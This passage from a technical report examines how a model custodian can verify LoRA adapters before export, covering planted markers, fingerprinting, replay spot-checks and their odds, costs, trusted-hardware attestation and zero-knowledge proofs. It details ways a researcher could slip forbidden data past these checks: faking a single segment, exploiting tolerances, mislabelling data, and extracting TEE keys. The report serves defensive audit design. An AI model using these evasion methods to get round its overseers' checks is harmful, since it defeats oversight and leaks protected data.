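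Closed models, however, are much larger than those tested, and the memorisation effect grew with size. The custodian can check whether the memorisation test works on its model by training a small adapter on known data and seeing whether each segment stands out. The test adds little if the custodian can replay training exactly, but is more useful when the original run used different hardware and replay needs a generous tolerance. The data-derived seed is worthwhile in both cases and adds almost no overhead.

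### Markers planted in the data

Zhang, Pal and colleagues tested LoRA models directly in *vTune*, but for a different purpose. Their method is for a customer who pays a company to fine-tune a model on her data and wants to check that it did. Before sending the data, she copies a few examples, adds an unusual phrase (the trigger) to the end of each copied prompt, and puts another (the signature) at the start of each copied answer. After the fine-tuning, she sends the model prompts with the trigger and counts how often the signature comes back.

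Markers appeared in about 0.5% of the examples in most of the seven datasets, and the fine-tuned models usually gave the signature in more than 90% of cases. The lowest rate, 36% for Llama 2 7B on Japanese news summaries, still passed the test's 10% threshold. The original models had practically no chance of producing the phrases. A company that knew how the customer had generated the signature, but not the signature itself, would have about a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of passing. The method also worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the customer never sees the weights.

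That tiny probability only concerns guessing the phrase and doesn't show how much of the dataset the company used. Zhang, Pal and colleagues calculate that, for a dataset of 10,000 examples with 50 markers, a company that trained on a random 51% of the data would have an even chance of passing a test that required half the markers. The test also can't show how many steps the training took or whether the company used LoRA or retrained all the weights. A failed test doesn't prove that the company skipped the data, because the model may have trained on it without learning the markers.

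In an export request, the custodian would plant the markers in the dataset and the researcher would do the training. She knows her own dataset, so she could find the markers by comparing the two versions, then keep them and add forbidden data. The markers would still reveal an honest mistake, such as training on last month's version of the file, and the custodian would need only about ten prompts to check. But a researcher who wants to study how fine-tuning changes a model may not want an artificial behaviour in it.

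In experiments on recipe datasets of up to 100,000 examples, the model learned the signature from five marked examples but not from one or two. This suggests that LoRA training can pick up a rare pattern, but that seeing an example once may change the adapter only slightly. A slight change could still be enough for the memorisation test, which averages small improvements over many examples.

### Inferring the data from the finished adapter

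If the custodian has no usable record, it can still examine the adapter itself. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) trained 36 adapters for a small open model on 18 public datasets from five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. Rane then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the domain of an adapter whose dataset was absent from the classifier's training data.

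The classifier was right 42% of the time when it used statistics of the adapter's weights, 61% with the model's internal activations on 200 neutral prompts such as "Describe your morning routine", and 64% with the model's answers to those prompts. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. For the weight statistics, the 95% interval ran from 19% to 64% once Rane allowed for two adapters coming from each dataset, so that result could be due to chance. He suspects that these statistics missed useful information because they didn't include the directions of the weight changes.

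Accuracy of 64% is much too low to justify rejecting an export, but a mismatch with the declared data could be a reason to look more closely. If the researcher declares a set of Python exercises and the adapter looks like it was trained on medical text, someone should ask her why. A match is less informative, because an adapter that looks like code might come from the declared exercises, from someone else's confidential code, or from the exercises plus a few forbidden documents.

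Rane's classifier did much better at matching an adapter to one of the 18 datasets when it had seen another adapter from the same dataset. It was then right every time when working from weights, even on additional adapters he trained on newly drawn samples. A custodian could therefore train a few adapters on the declared dataset and on plausible alternatives, and check which of them the researcher's file resembles. The custodian would have to use the researcher's settings, because the weight statistics depend on more than the data. When Rane changed the rank from 16 to 64, the classifier labelled all five new adapters medical, although only one was.

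*Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (Cheung, Dantam and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses only generated images to tell whether an image-generation service runs a known base model, a LoRA adaptation of it or an unrelated model. The test perfectly separated the base model from five adaptations, but it doesn't identify the data used to train an adaptation.

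### Checks that never use the training data

*PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the prover's data private even during verification by using watermarks, patterns of bits hidden in a model's weights that anyone with the right key can read. It divides training into stages and hides a new watermark in each. The prover computes each watermark by hashing the previous stage's final weights together with a secret number from the verifier, so each watermark depends on the one before. She continues each stage until its watermark is readable. To check a stage, the verifier takes the checkpoints at its start and end, computes the expected watermark from the starting weights, and looks for it in the final weights. The verifier also measures the model's accuracy on a public test set.

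In tests on two types of image classifier and a small text classifier, the watermarks were 99% readable, and verification took 1.5% to 10% as much computation as ordinary proof-of-learning. Forging a record took 1.1 to 4 times the resources of producing an honest one. Like the original proof-of-learning guarantee, this does not stop a researcher from hiding her data, because she could train on forbidden text, insert every watermark correctly and pass verification. The watermark would also add hidden information to a file that the custodian is trying to keep free of it.

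Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, instead try to reconstruct suitable training data from the checkpoints. The verifier starts with arbitrary images, trains on them from one recorded checkpoint, and measures how far the result is from a later one. It then adjusts the images to reduce that distance, repeating the process 300 times. If the record is genuine, the images should come to resemble real training data in the ways that matter for learning. To test this, the verifier trains new models on them and measures the models' accuracy on real images. When several people claim the same model, the verifier accepts the claim whose record gives the highest accuracy.

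With the largest sets of reconstructed images, the honest record had higher accuracy than the best forgery in all six combinations of dataset and network. Its accuracy was 7% to 19% higher on CIFAR-10 and 17% to 41% higher on CIFAR-100, so the margin was sometimes narrow. With 100 images or fewer, a forged record had higher accuracy than the honest one in most of the combinations that could be tested.

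A custodian with no rival record for comparison would need a fixed pass mark. Chang and colleagues also assume that the forger does less work than honest training would take, and they leave language models to future work. If a verifier can recover useful training data from the checkpoints, a researcher who hands over her checkpoints but not her data may still reveal something about the data.

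## What does it cost to re-derive or spot-check an adapter?

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning so that the verifier wouldn't have to repeat the whole run. That makes sense for a large model trained from scratch over several months. An adapter may take less than an hour to train, so a custodian that replays only part of the run accepts the weaknesses of spot-checks to save a dollar or two.

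### A worked example

Suppose the closed base model has the shape of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers and about 8 billion weights. The researcher trains a rank-16 adapter on the query and value projections, two of the matrices that attention uses in each layer. The run covers 20 million tokens in 1,000 steps, and she saves a checkpoint every 10 steps, which makes 100 segments. The run with 16,000 dialogues was about this size, with 24 million tokens over three epochs. The figures for this example are rough arithmetic, not published measurements.

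The query matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and the value matrix 4,096 by 1,024, so each layer gets

16 · (4,096 + 4,096) + 16 · (4,096 + 1,024) = 212,992

trained weights, and the 32 layers together get about 6.8 million. Adam adds two running averages for each of them. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint takes up

6.8 million · 3 · 4 bytes ≈ 82 megabytes

and 100 checkpoints take up about 8 gigabytes.

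Training takes roughly four operations per base weight per token:

4 · 8 billion · 20 million = 6.4 · 10¹⁷ operations

A GPU that performs 4 · 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the training run in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. A full re-derivation replays the run from the base model to the final adapter, so it takes as long as the original. At $3 per GPU-hour, it costs about $1.30.

Adapter size affects storage much more than computation. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters on the attention matrices alone learned less well than adapters on every layer, so many researchers will want larger ones. At rank 256 on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an adapter has 0.70 billion weights. Each checkpoint would then take 8.4 gigabytes and the whole record 840 gigabytes, but computation would rise by only about 13%.

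### Why four operations and not six

The usual estimate for training a language model is six operations per weight per token, which *DATE-LM* (2025) also uses. Multiplying a token's values by a weight matrix takes one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or two operations. Ordinary training does three calculations of this size for every matrix W:

- the forward pass, which multiplies the layer's input by W
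- the gradient for the layer's input, which the backward pass hands down to the layers below
- the gradient for W itself

LoRA skips the weight gradient for W because W is frozen. It still computes the input gradient, since adapters in the layers below need it. That leaves four operations per base weight. The adapter's matrices add six operations for each of their 6.8 million weights, which increases the total by about 0.1%.

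Thinking Machines and *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) both count two large multiplications for LoRA and three for full fine-tuning. The count ignores the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which can be substantial for long texts. It also assumes that the GPU keeps the intermediate results of the forward pass in memory. Many training programs discard them to save space and recompute them during the backward pass. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) notes that this repeats the forward multiplication by the frozen weights. That brings the factor back to six, and the example then takes 40 minutes.

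Timings only partly match the count. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, LoRA took 72% as long as full fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 8B and 69% as long for Qwen3-14B, both close to two-thirds. But *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found LoRA about 15% slower than full fine-tuning on eight GPUs, using a standard library not optimized for speed.

### How fast the hardware really runs

The assumed speed of 4 · 10¹⁴ operations a second is about 40% of the advertised 16-bit peak of an NVIDIA H100, and LoRA runs may well be slower than this assumed speed. In *LoRAFusion*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025) found that adding an adapter slowed a layer by about 40% in the forward pass and 36% in the backward pass, although it added less than 1% to the weights. The GPU spent the extra time moving large intermediate results in and out of memory. In the example, only two of the seven large matrices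 in each layer have adapters, so the slowdown should be smaller.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, provide a direct check on the speed. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on an NVIDIA RTX 6000D, using deterministic settings, and each step took 3.80 seconds for 32 examples of up to 512 tokens. If every example was full length, the GPU performed

4 · 8 billion · 16,384 / 3.80 ≈ 1.4 · 10¹⁴

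operations a second, about a third of the assumed speed. The full re-derivation would then take 76 minutes and cost about $4. Some of the difference comes from the deterministic settings, which lengthened the steps of a 7-billion-weight model by 13% for texts of 512 tokens and by 50% for texts of 2,048. A custodian that wants an exact replay has to accept this slowdown in the original run as well.

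### A larger model and more data

The next table repeats the arithmetic for a billion tokens and a model with the shape of Llama 3.1 70B, keeping the rank and the number of tokens per step the same.

| | 8 billion weights, 20 million tokens | 70 billion weights, 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 6.8 million | 33 million |
| One checkpoint | 82 megabytes | 393 megabytes |
| Training steps | 1,000 | 50,000 |
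| Record with a checkpoint every 10 steps | 8 gigabytes | 2 terabytes |
| Operations | 6.4 · 10¹⁷ | 2.8 · 10²⁰ |
| GPU time at 4 · 10¹⁴ a second | 27 minutes | 194 hours |
| GPU time at 1.4 · 10¹⁴ a second | 76 minutes | 556 hours |
| Price at $3 per GPU-hour | $1.30 to $4 | $580 to $1,700 |

The larger run doesn't fit on one GPU. Zhu and colleagues report that a LoRA run on Llama 3.1 70B needs 142 gigabytes of memory, and their H100s had 80 each. Eight GPUs would need one to three days if the work were divided perfectly among them. The custodian could shrink the record to 39 gigabytes by asking for a checkpoint every 500 steps.

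Splitting the steps of a replay from the base model across machines can't make it faster, because each step depends on the result of the one before. If replay is exact, however, the custodian can replay the segments between recorded checkpoints in parallel. The first segment must start from the declared starting values, and each segment must end with exactly the bits that begin the next, so checking every segment separately is as good as one long replay. This equivalence doesn't hold if the check allows a tolerance, because small gaps can add up across segments.

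### The odds of catching a false segment

Suppose that k of the N segments in a record are false and that the custodian replays s of them, chosen at random after the researcher has committed to the record. If replay exposes every false segment it covers, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s things out of n. The fraction is the chance that all the replays miss. With 100 segments, 10 of them false, a first replay misses with probability 90/100. If it does, the next misses with probability 89/99, then 88/98, and so on. The product of ten such fractions is 0.33, so ten replays catch the researcher 67% of the time.

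| False segments out of 100 | Caught by 10 replays | Replays needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95 |
| 2 | 19% | 78 |
| 5 | 42% | 45 |
| 10 | 67% | 25 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 5 |

If only one segment is false, the custodian's chance of catching it equals the share of the run that the custodian replays. A 95% chance requires replaying 95 of the 100 segments, which saves 80 seconds of the 27 minutes a full replay takes.

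More frequent checkpoints help a little. With a checkpoint at every step, a false stretch of ten steps covers ten of the run's 1,000 segments. If the custodian replays 100 segments, still a tenth of the run, it has a 65% chance of finding the stretch instead of 10%. The record grows to 82 gigabytes. But a researcher who knows about the extra checkpoints can fit her change into one step, which processes 20,000 tokens, and the chance of finding it falls back to 10%.

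Small changes are harder to catch by spot-checking in longer runs. In the larger example, which has 5,000 segments, replaying ten would still give about a 65% chance of catching someone who had falsified a tenth of the run, but only a 0.2% chance of catching a single false segment.

### Why one segment can be enough

Spot-checks suit disputes about computing effort because a dishonest company can't save much without running a large risk of being caught. Faking one segment out of 100 saves it 1% of its costs. To save half, it has to fake 50, and ten replays would almost certainly expose that.

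A researcher who wants to get something past the custodian may need only one segment. In the example, a segment covers 200,000 tokens, about two novels' worth of text, which leaves plenty of room for confidential records. She could also skip the training in one segment and write whatever she likes into the adapter, which holds 27 megabytes at four bytes per weight. If she trains honestly afterwards, the later segments replay correctly because they start from the altered checkpoint. Xia and colleagues note that, with tampering in general, later steps can be correct computations from a corrupted starting state. The record then contains only one false segment, but its effects carry through to the exported file.

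Repeated checks improve the odds of catching the researcher only over many exports. If she did this in each of 20 exports and the custodian replayed a tenth of every run, it would have an 88% chance of catching her at least once. That might deter her, but if the custodian first caught her on the twelfth export, eleven files would already have been exported.

The custodian should always replay the last segment, because anything the researcher writes into the file then reaches the export unchanged by later training. The custodian should also replay any segment in which the weights moved unusually far, though training on forbidden text that resembles the declared data probably won't move them that much.

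### Do suspicious-looking steps deserve more checks?

Xia and colleagues tested whether a training record can help an auditor choose which steps to check. In ReplayAudit, the company doing the training hashes a record of every step, including the loss and the size of the weight update, and saves a checkpoint every five steps. After the company has sealed the record, the auditor ranks the steps by how unusual their loss and update size are. The auditor then uses about four-fifths of the checks on steps chosen at random from the top 15%, and the rest on steps chosen at random from all those not already picked.

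How well this worked depended on the kind of tampering. In three 200-step LoRA runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, the company trained five steps at four times the declared learning rate, and the top 15% contained three of the five each time. The auditor needed 19 checks for a 90% chance of selecting an altered step, compared with 74 if it chose uniformly at random. In three other runs, the company skipped five weight updates in each, and the top 15% contained only one of the 15 skipped updates. The auditor needed 92 checks in two of those runs, more than with random selection, and 33 in the third. It also needed 92 in a test where the company reported smooth, ordinary values for the steps it had altered.

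Xia and colleagues calculated these numbers from the positions of the altered steps, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Swapped training data would presumably look more like ordinary training to a custodian than a quadrupled learning rate does. Choosing segments uniformly is therefore safer.

Their timings also show that checking 10% of the steps can take much more than 10% of the training time. A 100-step run on the 7-billion-weight model took 363 seconds. An audit of ten random steps took 145 seconds, 40% as long, even though it stopped at the eighth after finding a false report there. To check a step, the auditor had to replay everything since the last checkpoint, and also the previous interval if the step was the first one after a checkpoint. In all, it loaded the model and replayed 34 steps, some of them more than once. A custodian that checks whole segments avoids the repeated work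 but still has to load the model.

### AFTUNE's smaller blocks

AFTUNE, the auditing system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, is designed for a client who sends her data and settings to a company that fine-tunes its own closed model. She never sees the weights, but wants to check that the company did what she paid for. Applied here, AFTUNE would audit the custodian, so it would better suit a researcher who doubts that the custodian ran her job correctly than a custodian checking a researcher's export request.

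Because the client can't hold the model, the checks take place on the company's premises, inside an enclave on an ordinary processor. The enclave in the tests had 16 gigabytes of memory, too little to repeat a training step on the whole model. AFTUNE therefore divides the run into blocks, each covering a group of consecutive layers over a group of consecutive steps. By default, a block covers four layers for eight steps.

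At every step, the company stores the activations (the layers' intermediate outputs) passed forward and the gradients passed backward across the edges of each block. It also stores the trained weights and optimizer state at the start and end of the eight steps, and sends the client hashes of everything. After training, the client picks some blocks to check. For each one, the enclave loads the stored values, checks them against the hashes, repeats the forward pass, backward pass and weight updates, and compares the results with the record, allowing a small tolerance. She learns only whether each block passed. Neighbouring blocks share edges, so each block's inputs come either from other blocks, which she could also check, or from the original model and her own data.

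For LoRA at rank 64 on the query and value projections, the measured overheads for 2,048 training examples were as follows.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Training without AFTUNE | 45.1 seconds | 79.7 seconds |
| Training with AFTUNE | 52.8 seconds (17% more) | 90.7 seconds (14% more) |
| Storage | 117.5 gigabytes | 152.2 gigabytes |
| Checking one block in the enclave | 34.2 seconds | 41.1 seconds |

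Saving the adapter only at every eighth group of steps barely reduced the storage, to 114.8 gigabytes for Llama, because the adapter is tiny and nearly all the space goes to activations and gradients. These are as large for LoRA as for full fine-tuning. If the 16,000 dialogues are about as long as the examples in this test, three epochs would produce a record of nearly 3 terabytes, whereas the ordinary record took up about 9 gigabytes.

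At the default batch size of 16, the Llama run has 128 blocks. Checking them all in sequence would take about 73 minutes, while the run itself took less than one minute on a GPU. The client can use several enclaves at once or check a sample. Her chance of detecting fraud follows the same formula as before, but false data is harder to find when the blocks are small. If the company swaps some training examples, only the blocks that contain the first layers are false, because the layers above correctly process whatever they receive. A company that replaced 10% of the examples could leave only two blocks false, and a client who checked a fifth of all blocks would catch the swap 36% of the time. Her chances would be better if she checked only the blocks that take in the data.

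A custodian that can load its own model on its own GPUs has no reason to store activations or work in blocks. AFTUNE becomes useful if the researcher or an outside referee has to verify a run without seeing the weights.

### Costs that the arithmetic leaves out

For the smaller example, the replay is probably the cheapest part of the job. Someone also has to restore the software, locate the files, compare the results and record the decision. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends four hours on this, the labour costs $400, while the GPU costs at most $4. Scripts can reduce the labour for later exports, but someone has to write and maintain them.

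An exact replay also requires the right hardware to be available when the custodian needs it. A custodian that kept eight GPUs idle for a three-month project in case of an export would spend about $52,000 on them at $3 per GPU-hour, far more than any replay in these examples. It can avoid most of that cost by replaying the run on the researcher's machines as soon as she has finished, before it updates the software or assigns the GPUs to someone else. If it waits until she asks for the export six months later, it may have to pay to rebuild the original environment.

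Honest replays sometimes fail. The custodian then has to look for the cause and probably replay at least part of the run again. For the larger example, that could take another day or more on eight GPUs. The custodian can lose less time by comparing hashes during the replay and stopping at the first mismatch. Xia and colleagues also have their verifier return "inconclusive" when its own execution fails, so that a crash on the auditor's side doesn't count as evidence against the other party. A custodian would need a similar rule, and a policy on how long an export can wait while someone investigates.

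The work also grows with the number of adapters. People who fine-tune models often train several variants in parallel, as Zhu and colleagues note, and a researcher may want to export all of them for comparison. Twenty adapters like the one in the smaller example need between 9 and 25 GPU-hours of replay. LoRAFusion can train four adapters together on the same GPUs, 1.47 times as fast on average as standard software, but its results match those of ordinary training only to within numerical precision. A custodian who used it to replay adapters together would lose the exact match unless the researcher had trained them together in the same way. Besides replay, each adapter may need its own data and code review.

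Fully re-deriving an adapter from a long reinforcement-learning run takes a lot of compute, even if the adapter is small, because the run involves so much text. Thinking Machines found that rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning in its reinforcement-learning tests, so the checkpoints can be very small, about 36 megabytes for an adapter on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B. But one of its runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers to each. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per answer, that makes 320 million tokens, 16 times as many as in the smaller example, and replaying the weight updates would take about 7 hours on one GPU. Regenerating the answers as well would be slow, because the model produces one token at a time.

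DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, trained on 5.3 million answers. If a researcher trained an adapter for the 8-billion-weight model on that many answers, at 5,000 tokens each, replaying the updates alone would take about 590 GPU-hours. For a run this size, the custodian might replay all the updates from the saved answers but regenerate only a random sample of the answers. The odds in the table would then apply to the answers, and a few false ones would probably go undetected.

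## Can attestation or a cryptographic proof replace replay?

For a small adapter, replay costs a few dollars of GPU time, but the custodian needs the researcher's data and hardware that closely matches the original. It may not have the data if they are confidential, or the hardware if the run took place in a partner's data centre. Attestation by trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs both avoid a second run by the custodian. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs.

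### How trusted hardware signs a training run

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or TEE, where even the machine's administrator can't read or change it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on machines that combine an Intel processor with NVIDIA GPUs. On such a machine, an attested adapter run could go as follows:

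1. The researcher and the custodian agree on a software image that contains the training program, and each computes its hash.
2. The processor starts the image as a virtual machine, encrypts its memory with keys that the host never holds, and computes a hash of the software it loaded. This hash is the measurement.
3. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and signs a report about itself. It releases the keys for its encrypted link to the processor only after the signatures check out.
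4. The training program hashes the base model, the dataset and the settings as it loads them, trains the adapter, and hashes the result.
5. The program gives the processor a combined hash, and the processor signs it together with the measurement.
6. The custodian checks that the signatures lead back to Intel and NVIDIA, that the measurement equals the agreed hash, and that the combined hash fits the declared inputs and the file the researcher wants to export.

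With H for the hash function and ∘ for joining strings, the combined hash could be

c = H( H(base model) ∘ H(dataset) ∘ H(settings) ∘ H(adapter) )

The hardware does the measuring and signing, but someone has to write the hashing in step 4 into the training program.

Attestation ties the adapter to the data the program read, whereas replay can only show that the declared data lead to the adapter. This is why batches with matching gradients were a threat to replay. With attestation, once the program has hashed a forbidden dataset, the researcher can't declare a different one afterwards, however similar its gradients are.

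### What the custodian has to trust

The measurement covers the software at launch, not what people do with it later. An image with a terminal and a Python interpreter has the same hash whether the researcher trains honestly or copies base weights into the adapter file. The agreed image therefore has to contain a fixed training program that is the only way to write to the output, and someone has to review that program as carefully as an entry on the list of accepted training methods.

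In the run above, a TEE alone seems able to show which data was used and whether the optimizer followed the rules, because the measured program hashes the data and does the updates itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) says that TEEs alone can't show either. That is true of the paper's own design, where the TEE protects the program that selects the batches, but the activations and gradients normally stay outside.

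The custodian also has to trust the chip makers, because the chain of signatures ends with their keys and depends on their firmware. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) consider this a serious weakness for international agreements, since a handful of firms make the chips. It is probably less serious for a custodian that already keeps its weights on the same firms' hardware.

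Physical access is a bigger concern. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) lists probing of the memory bus among the attacks that memory encryption is meant to prevent. Researchers have nevertheless extracted signing keys from processors with TEEs, in 2018 through a flaw in Intel's chips (the Foreshadow attack) and in 2025 with a device connected between the processor and its memory (TEE.fail). Intel released firmware updates against Foreshadow, but Intel and AMD don't claim that their TEEs stop physical attacks like TEE.fail. Someone with a stolen key could sign a statement about a run that never happened. A partner that owns the data centre can attach a device to the memory, unlike a researcher who works remotely in the custodian's enclave.

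### What attestation adds to the cost

According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the encrypted link between processor and GPU adds less than 7% overhead when an 8-billion-weight Llama model answers prompts, and almost none for a 70-billion-weight model. Training an adapter on a single GPU should have similarly low overhead, because little data crosses the link at each step. For example, a batch of 16 dialogues with 500 tokens each is 32 kilobytes at four bytes per token. A run on several GPUs could slow down much more, because the GPUs must encrypt all the gradients or intermediate results they exchange at every step.

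Akgül and colleagues measured an overhead of 3–6% when they ran their batch selection and monitoring software in a TEE. The heavy computation ran outside it, so the figure doesn't cover training on a confidential GPU.

Many older GPUs have no confidential mode, and training a large model entirely on a protected processor is usually too slow. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a compromise for training with added noise, which limits what a model can reveal about any one example. The processor's TEE holds the weights, the optimizer state and the random numbers. An ordinary GPU computes the gradients, and the TEE checks a random sample of them by recomputing it. Whoever controls the GPU can't edit the weights directly but could return a false gradient, and the TEE would probably miss a single one because it checks only a sample.

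### How to prove a training step

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip. It lets an honest prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. In a proof of fine-tuning, the prover first commits to the base weights, the dataset and the adapter's starting values. The prover can commit to the dataset with a Merkle tree, in which each hash is computed from the two below it and the single hash at the top commits to the whole dataset. Showing that one of 16,000 dialogues belongs to the dataset then takes only about 14 hashes from the tree.

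She then has to express each training step as equations that hold only if she did the step correctly. Most proof systems use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so they replace floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones. To keep 14 binary digits after the point, for example, the prover multiplies every number by 2¹⁴ = 16,384 and rounds. 0.5 becomes 8,192 and 0.25 becomes 4,096. Their product is

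8,192 · 4,096 / 16,384 = 2,048

which stands for 0.125.

Most of the work in a training step is matrix multiplication, and there is a shortcut for checking it. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the prover claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random vector r, say (1, 2), and computes

A(Br) = A(17, 23) = (63, 143)

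Cr = (63, 143)

The results match. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion to recompute the product. A false product can pass with an unlucky choice of r, but proof systems draw their random numbers from a range so large that this practically never happens.

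The shortcut, Freivalds' algorithm, doesn't work directly with floating-point numbers. The two sides add their terms in different orders and round differently, so even a correct product can fail the check. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method called sumcheck. The prover claims a value for a very large sum, and the verifier replaces the variables one at a time with random numbers until one value is left to check. The prover's commitments keep the matrices hidden.

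Functions such as exponentials don't reduce to additions and multiplications. For these, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. VeriLoRA uses tables with 65,536 entries and splits large inputs into five parts so that each part fits in a table.

The same methods cover the gradients and the weight updates. To link the steps, the prover shows that each one starts from the weights the previous one produced. She can also merge two proofs into one by proving that a verifier would have accepted both, and repeating this in pairs reduces 3,000 step proofs to one after 12 rounds.

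### How long the proofs take

Liao and colleagues, who released an earlier version of their paper as *zkLoRA* (2025), tested six models with 3 to 13 billion weights on one NVIDIA A100 GPU. They proved one training step on one example. Akgül and colleagues report on proofs for whole runs, with batches of 64 examples and texts of 2,048 tokens.

| | VeriLoRA, 3 billion weights | VeriLoRA, 13 billion weights (OPT) | Verifiable Fine-Tuning, ranks 8 and 16 |
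|---|---|---|---|
| Examples per step | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| Proving one step | 122 seconds | 249 seconds | 17 and 31 seconds |
| Data for the verifier | 136 megabytes of commitments | 233 megabytes of commitments | 4.1-megabyte proof of the whole run |
| Verification | 1.9 seconds per step | 3.7 seconds per step | 0.2 seconds for the whole run |

VeriLoRA also takes 156 to 554 seconds to commit to a model's weights, though this should be necessary only once for a frozen base model. Without a proof, the training step on the smallest model in the table took 0.89 seconds. Liao and colleagues describe their method as about three orders of magnitude slower than ordinary training, but by their figures the slowdown for this model is a factor of 137, or about 310 with the commitments included.

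The researcher's run of 3,000 steps with 16 dialogues each processes 48,000 examples. If the proving time grows in proportion, VeriLoRA would need

48,000 · 122 seconds ≈ 68 days

on one GPU for a model with 3 billion weights, and 138 days for the larger one. Several GPUs could share the work, because the prover can save the weights from every step and prove the steps in parallel. Even so, the proof would take over a hundred times as much computing as a replay.

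By Akgül and colleagues' figures, proving the same number of steps would take only 14 to 26 hours, even though their batches are four times larger. These figures warrant caution, partly because the description of their fine-tuning configuration gives the ranks, batch size and optimizer settings but no base model or size. Their estimate of how the work of proving grows includes the adapter's weights and attention but omits the multiplications by the frozen base weights, which make up nearly all the computation in a LoRA step. The reported run lengths are also hard to reconcile, since one pass through their main dataset of 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, but they describe proofs that combine 10,000 steps per epoch. VeriLoRA's timings therefore seem the safer guide for a custodian.

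### Which computation does the proof cover?

Both systems prove a fixed-point version of the training, not the floating-point run a GPU would normally do. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this gap unacceptable for training, because the aim is to prove what the GPUs did. For an export, it may be enough to take out the adapter from the fixed-point run. The researcher would have to check that this adapter still behaves as she wants, since it would differ slightly from the one her ordinary training produces.

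In Akgül and colleagues' tests, the fixed-point runs came close to ordinary ones. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2–3%. But they also allow an error in each weight update, which brings back the problem of the tolerance:

τ = δ + ε

Here δ is the permitted error in softmax (the function that turns attention scores into proportions), and ε is the permitted fixed-point rounding error. The default δ is 0.003. Adam typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, and 0.0002 is a common learning rate for LoRA. Taken literally, the rule would accept an error 15 times the size of the update. Over 3,000 steps, a forger could move every weight by up to 9, which is far enough to turn almost any starting values into almost any adapter.

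The implementation may apply the error limits more strictly than the paper's formula suggests. When Akgül and colleagues altered the learning rate or an optimizer constant, the proof failed immediately because it compares those values with the declared ones. This result doesn't rule out that a forger who declares the right values could exploit the tolerance. A custodian should therefore ask what tolerance a proof allows, as it would for a replay.

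A proof that hides the data also makes a privacy review harder. In one case study, the trainer proves that no more than 5% of the examples in each epoch are medical, and the auditor never sees the examples. The proof relies on labels stored with the data. If the researcher labels a patient record as general text, the proof still passes, unless someone the custodian trusts has checked the labels before the researcher commits to the dataset.

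### A proposal for frontier training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the floating-point computation itself for the largest training runs. Before training, the developer publishes a combined hash of the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. A device the auditor trusts records hashes of the traffic between machines, which makes it harder for the developer to invent a run.

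The auditor then chooses steps to check. The developer repeats each chosen step on its own GPUs and proves that randomly selected numbers in the results are correct, down to the rounding. The developer still has to replay these steps, but the auditor never needs the weights. This works only if the developer can repeat its training bit for bit.

Checking every number in a matrix would take too long, so the auditor samples 4,605 of them. If a fraction f of the numbers is wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is

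(1 − f)^4,605

The chance of missing the errors is about 10⁻²⁰ if 1% of the numbers are wrong, and about 1% if 0.1% are wrong. A single wrong number among the 34 million in one of the matrices would almost always go unnoticed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved their guarantee for changes affecting less than 1% of the numbers, and they rely on the hashes and the network record to catch some of these changes.

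Most of the proposal's figures are estimates. A full-step proof for a model with 405 billion weights would take about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. That calculation assumes that each GPU can prove a million equations a second and that each multiplication with its addition takes about 90 equations. The developer's overhead would be 2–10% of the training cost, and a working system could be ready in about 36 months. Nobody has yet demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic for a full language model, even a small one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest milestone on their list of 13 open problems. The title's claim that such verification "is possible" is therefore more a prediction than a result. The design also excludes reinforcement learning for now and targets the original training of large models, not adapters.

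Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that deterministic settings slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with texts of 8,192. Xia and colleagues had found a 50% slowdown at 2,048 tokens on different hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose a deterministic version of each operation individually instead of using PyTorch's general setting, which might explain part of the gap. A custodian that plans to replay adapter training could try the same approach.

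### Proofs that limit the size of a change

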